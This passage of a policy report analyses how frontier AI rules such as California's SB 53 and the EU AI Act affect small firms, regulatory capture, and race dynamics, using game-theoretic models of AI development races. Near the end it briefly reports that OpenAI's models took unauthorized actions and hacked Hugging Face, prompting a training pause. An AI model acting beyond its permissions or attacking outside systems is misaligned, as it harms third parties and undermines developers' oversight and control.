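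The GDPR evidence suggests that a costly rule can hurt small firms when it applies to nearly everyone, and the experience of small medical-device firms supports this. The evidence is less relevant to SB 53, which exempts the kinds of firm that the GDPR seems to have hurt. It would apply better to a licensing law with a low threshold, or to rules for everyday uses of AI. The bill in Rinehart's article, California's AB 1018, would have regulated automated decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. The chatbots estimated that it would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over ten years. That estimate is also unreliable, but the bill's broad scope makes the concern about small firms more reasonable.

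### Open-weight models and firms that build on them

SB 53 has no general exemption for open-weight developers. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so a developer above the threshold has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases the weights. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, which helps a company that can't see how others use its model. Developers that give their models away may find the cost of complying harder to bear because they earn less from each model.

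A start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model is probably outside SB 53, which defines a frontier developer by the computation that the developer itself has used or intends to use. Using 10^23 operations to adapt a model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26 would leave the start-up far below the threshold. But the law's definition of a frontier model adds the original training run to later modifications, so the start-up's status is open to some dispute. Adding a sentence to say that the original computation doesn't count toward a fine-tuner's total would remove that doubt without reducing safety at the leading labs.

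The answer is clearer in the EU. Under AI Act guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. Epoch AI estimates that training Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25, more than Mistral used to train its first Large model, so few start-ups will exceed that threshold by accident. The Act also exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

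Frontier rules affect firms that build on closed models mainly through their suppliers. Every product that relied on Fable 5 had to switch to another model during its withdrawal, and the companies approved for early access to GPT-5.6 had a 13-day head start over any start-up left off the list. Neither the withdrawal nor the staged release created compliance work for small firms, but they could lose customers because of either one. Reserving some early-access places for small companies would reduce the disadvantage from staged releases.

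### Do large labs want rules that shut out rivals?

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape rules to serve themselves at the public's expense. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. The fixed-cost argument makes the charge plausible in theory, since a company that can easily afford $5 million in compliance costs could gain if the same costs ruined a competitor.

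Amodei replied later that month that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He also said Anthropic had supported SB 53's revenue exemption and proposed an early version of it. The first point is only partly convincing, because start-ups that train rival models are Anthropic's competitors. The exemption is better evidence, because a company trying to burden small rivals would be unlikely to ask lawmakers to exempt them.

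The lobbying record also counts against the charge. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another technology trade group opposed it unless lawmakers made changes. These groups' members include some of the largest technology companies, and their opposition would be strange if large companies generally expected to profit from the law. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the last amendments.

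OpenAI's later support for tougher rules in California is harder to interpret. It came after the Hugging Face hack, but the rules could also hinder competitors. OpenAI's motives matter less than which developers would have to comply. A law that covers only the five to ten largest developers imposes costs on them that smaller rivals avoid.

Regulatory capture is a more serious danger with licensing and mandatory outside testing, because complying takes more than money. Companies that already work with METR or CAISI know what the evaluators want and may have booked their time. A newcomer would have to wait its turn, possibly for months. The White House's unpublished review framework gives insiders a similar advantage. Publishing the standards and reserving some evaluation time for first-time applicants would help newcomers without weakening safety requirements.

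## How do developers change their behaviour in response to the rules?

A 30-day official review could slow a race between AI developers, leave it unchanged or make it more reckless, depending on how companies change their plans in response. A developer facing the review might drop 25 days of its own tests, submit an unfinished model or launch abroad first. Its competitors might relax because they feel less pressure, or hurry to overtake it.

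Nobody has measured most of these reactions, so the evidence comes mainly from mathematical models. In these models, a rule that binds every competitor usually reduces the danger much more than one that binds a single company. The models differ on whether competitors should know more about each other's progress, and in one of them a fixed waiting period makes releases less safe.

### A race in which safety costs speed

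*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

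A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a competitor's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a competitor's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing raises its payoff by s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the expected gain equals the loss, at a safety level of s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure is above 1.

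The table shows the chance of disaster that the paper's formulas give when μ = 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this model, disaster becomes more likely with more teams and more enmity between them. It becomes less likely as μ, the importance of skill relative to cutting corners, rises. When μ is high and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the risk.

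The model has no regulator, but we can add one. For two teams with e = 1 that don't know their capabilities, a law requiring a safety level of s = 0.9 from both would cut the chance of disaster from 50% to 10% and leave each team with an even chance of winning. If the law bound only one team, the other's best safety level would be about 0.75. The chance of disaster would still fall to about 20%, because a slower opponent lets the unregulated team take more care, but the regulated team's chance of winning would drop to 36%.

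### When does regulating a race help?

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines when competition leads to too little safety. In its model, companies race over many rounds, earning a small benefit each round and a large prize at the end. Unsafe development is k times as fast as safe development and costs less, but a company that always chooses it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Companies tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

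If the prize is large and close, two thresholds matter. When every company develops unsafely, they reach the prize k times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. That leaves them better off as a group if p is below 1 − 1/k. But an unsafe company also takes the prize from a safe one, so competition keeps rewarding unsafe development until p reaches 1 − 1/(3k). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%:

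- Below 33%, unsafe development is best for the companies as a group, and a rule against it makes them worse off.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all gain from being safe, but competition pushes them to be unsafe. Regulation helps here.
- Above 78%, the risk is high enough to make companies careful without a rule.

In a long race, steady income matters more than the distant prize, and safe companies often do well without regulation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 2022 follow-up, adds that punishing every unsafe choice can hold back useful innovation even in some short races. In a plain-language summary, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) advise against one rule for every AI race and suggest that the races expected to end soonest need regulation most.

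These thresholds are probably too lenient for frontier AI, because the model includes only the companies' gains and losses. A released pathogen would mostly hurt people outside the race, so a much smaller risk could justify a rule. Regulators also don't know p, or how close the prize is.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) gives some evidence from a laboratory version of the race about how people respond to competition. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more but could add up to a setback risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants took about as many risks at 60% as at 90%, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

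A later analysis of 338 participants found that the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high after an opponent's unsafe choice. Falling behind may also have led people to make unsafe choices, but that result was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers hadn't planned these tests in advance, and the participants weren't running AI companies. Still, the results suggest that a rule could change a company's behaviour more by restraining its competitors than by warning it about its own risks.

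### Minimum standards and fixed waits

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) compares four ways of preventing rushed launches, including minimum quality standards and fixed waiting periods. Qi considers two companies that start developing models at the same time and choose when to release them. Quality improves quickly at first and then more slowly. The company that releases first gets a larger share of the market, 70% in Qi's example, and revenue is worth less the later it arrives. The example measures time in arbitrary units.

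1. A company without competitors would release at time 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the lost time.
2. With a competitor, releasing slightly earlier turns half the market into 70% of it, so each company keeps moving its launch forward.
3. This stops at 0.38. Leading with a poor model is then worth the same as waiting until 2.40 and taking the other 30% of the market. Quality at that point is only 32% of the maximum.
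4. The best date for society is 2.64, when quality reaches 93%, because society also bears the harm from unfinished models.

A minimum standard of 93% solves the problem in this model. Neither company can launch below it, so neither gains by rushing.

Qi claims that a fixed waiting period makes matters worse because companies respond by racing to announce. A company must announce that its model is finished, then stop improving it until the wait ends. A wait of 0.19 would bring the announcement forward to 0.19 and leave the release at 0.38, so customers would get a worse model on the same day.

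| Rule | Announcement | Release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 | 32% |
| Wait of 0.19 with the model frozen, Qi's claim | 0.19 | 0.38 | 17% |
| The same wait, according to Qi's equations | 0.38 | 0.57 | 32% |
| Wait of 0.19 while work continues | 0.38 | 0.57 | 43% |
| Minimum standard of 93% | None needed | 2.64 | 93% |

Qi's equations don't support the race to announce that Qi describes. The wait lowers the value of leading and the value of following by the same proportion, so the best time to announce stays at 0.38. The wait then delays the release without changing the model's quality, which may be a good reason to avoid a frozen wait.

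Even on Qi's account, the harm depends on freezing the model during the wait. If the company can keep improving it, Qi accepts that the release comes later and the model is better. This assumes that the company doesn't start the waiting period earlier. If it could register an unfinished model at 0.19 and keep working on it, it could still launch at 0.38, and the wait would have no effect.

A waiting rule therefore needs to specify how complete a submitted model must be and which changes restart the waiting period. If every late change restarted it, developers would have a reason to leave faults unfixed. Qi cites China as a real example of a review that freezes the model, but Chinese developers can adjust a model and try again during the process.

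Minimum standards are also harder to use in practice than in the model. Qi points out that European bodies have repeatedly been late in writing technical standards for the AI Act, and an undefined standard can work like an open-ended delay. The model also assumes that better AI systems do less harm. That makes sense for harm from errors and weak safeguards, but a more capable system may also be better at cyberattacks, so a useful standard would have to measure safety separately from general quality.

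### A rule for one company or for all

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development or delay releases when safety measures fell behind, according to Qi. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that if the company stopped while competitors carried on, it "wouldn't actually help anyone".

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models when competing AI firms race and when they hold back. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome, and when it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable. In between, firms may settle into either racing or restraint, depending on what each expects the other to do.

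In one of their examples from this middle range, two evenly matched firms each earn about 16% more if both keep to a safe pace than if both race. But a leader that slows down until its competitor catches up, while the competitor keeps racing, earns 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. A law binding both firms could therefore help simply by assuring each that the other will slow down.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which competition makes firms deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose money. The size of the potential catastrophe doesn't affect their decision, because a firm that holds back would still suffer a catastrophe caused by someone else.

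*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the difference a common rule could make to three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the best common limit on research extends the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 4.1%. If only one lab adopts that limit, its competitors also slow down, but not all the way to the limit. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario, so these figures are not forecasts.

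In Gan's model, requiring labs to devote more computing power to safety reduces the risk of catastrophe less than a speed limit does. If every lab has to raise safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 25% but the labs still race, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Gan argues that the White House's September accord has the same limitation, because its audits may improve safety but don't reduce what each lab gains by going faster. The same could be true of a red-teaming mandate.

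Competition policy that protects small developers could also make the race harder to slow. In Qi's model, more competitors lead to earlier releases, and in Gan's main cases they lead to more total risk. Protecting small developers may still be worthwhile for other reasons.

### Does transparency calm a race?

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its competitor notices, so firms find it harder to show restraint as the gap between their internal and public models grows.

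The two models reach different results mainly because of timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a competitor is close only encourages them to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond later if a competitor breaks an informal agreement. Frontier developers make decisions repeatedly, so the second model seems closer to their situation, although a company that expects one decisive breakthrough might behave more like a team in the first.

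A rule that delays only public release could therefore make restraint harder, because competitors would wait longer to see a company's best model. California's quarterly summaries of internal risks don't solve this because they are confidential. Reporting internal progress to competitors would raise security and antitrust problems, but a regulator or independent evaluator could confirm that each company was keeping to a shared limit.

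### Moving, launching elsewhere and avoiding thresholds

Moving a company's headquarters does little to help it avoid the main frontier laws. The EU AI Act covers foreign providers that sell in Europe, and New York's law covers models with a link to the state. Abiri cites a Reuters report from May 2023 that OpenAI might leave the EU if the rules were too strict, but OpenAI was still launching products there in December 2026.

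Companies have also tried to avoid laws by citing the location of their servers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how Google argued that an Illinois law on biometric data didn't apply to processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photos and uploaded them from Illinois.

Developers can delay or withhold a product where a rule applies and launch it elsewhere. OpenAI released its Operator agent in Britain three weeks before releasing it in the EU, and Meta withheld some Llama models from European developers. This can reduce how much a rule slows a company, because the company still earns money and learns from users in other markets. The people the rule is meant to protect may still face a model's dangers, since a cyberattack can cross borders.

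Yew and colleagues list several lawful ways to avoid duties under the AI Act:

- A developer could use a large model to train a smaller one that stays below 10^25 operations but performs nearly as well.
- It could spread training over many devices, which makes the total computation hard to measure.
- It could choose benchmarks that make a model look less capable.
- It could present an education product as a general-purpose model to avoid the stricter rules for high-risk uses.
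- It could describe commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts.

They found little documentation of companies doing these things in response to the Act, though they suggest that companies may already have begun relabelling education products. Their clearer examples come from other industries. Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck, which faced easier environmental rules. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the law didn't cover.

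The incentive to avoid frontier rules may be weaker than these examples suggest. Yew and colleagues illustrate the Act's cost with the disputed 17% and €400,000 estimates, which concern high-risk applications. A developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would give up a lot by making it smaller to avoid a few million dollars of testing. The European Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold by designating it, and US laws count computation used for later modifications.

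Developers would have more reason to avoid a rule if it could stop a launch. The White House's review reportedly exempts open models, so a developer might escape a 30-day wait by publishing a model's weights. That would be worse for safety than an ordinary launch, because nobody can withdraw weights once others have downloaded them.

### Should a country give up safety rules to stay ahead?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri argues that if every country acts on this belief, all of them become less safe and none gains a lasting advantage. AI leads disappear too quickly to be worth the sacrifice, according to Abiri, good rules don't necessarily slow innovation, and being first doesn't protect a country from its own unsafe technology. Whichever country was ahead, a developer without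 safeguards could lose control of a model, or criminals could use the model to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

The security argument is the most persuasive part, while the claim that leads are disappearing is weaker. Abiri points out that the performance gap between US and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, but the US lead measured in time has persisted since 2023.

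Supporters of deregulation worry about losing that lead altogether. Vice President JD Vance warned in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Their argument is stronger if it accepts Abiri's point that leads are short. If the US is only six months ahead, repeated delays could erase its lead, and a Chinese developer that doesn't wait could build an equally dangerous model with fewer safeguards. Americans would then face much the same risk with less influence over the technology. If AI speeds up AI research, even a brief lead might grow into a lasting one.

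This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, and Fudenberg and Koh's example of a leader slowing down alone supports it. It is much weaker against rules that barely delay development. Publishing a safety report, or testing a model while researchers work on the next one, doesn't give China six months to catch up.

The gain from racing may also be smaller than its supporters assume. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that can either race or accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Racing lowers a country's safety level from 1 to 0.85. If the countries are equally capable, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% when technological uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), but only to 54% when it is high (σ = 1). When uncertainty is high, a self-interested country might decide that four percentage points aren't worth the danger,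 but nobody knows which value of σ is realistic.

### Could rules make development faster?

Clear rules could save time because developers would know what they need to do. Unclear standards seem to have delayed pioneering medical devices, and a published test for cyberattack safeguards might have prevented Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal of Fable 5. But this benefit comes from replacing unclear rules with clear ones, so it doesn't show that development is faster under clear rules than under none.

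Rules could also make customers more willing to buy AI, and the extra revenue could pay for more computing power. Abiri says that investment flows towards regulated markets and that companies report good governance streamlines their work, but much of the research Abiri cites is about environmental regulation. One of the cited works, a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. But under European data protection law, investment in EU start-ups fell relative to investment in American ones.

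Preventing accidents may be the most plausible way for a rule to save development time. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in 2026 after its models took unauthorized actions. A safety rule that delayed each model by one day would save as much time as it took if it lowered the chance of a two-week pause by about seven percentage points per model. Preventing a longer pause would justify a longer delay. But no study has shown that a legal requirement prevented a pause at a frontier developer, and SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.
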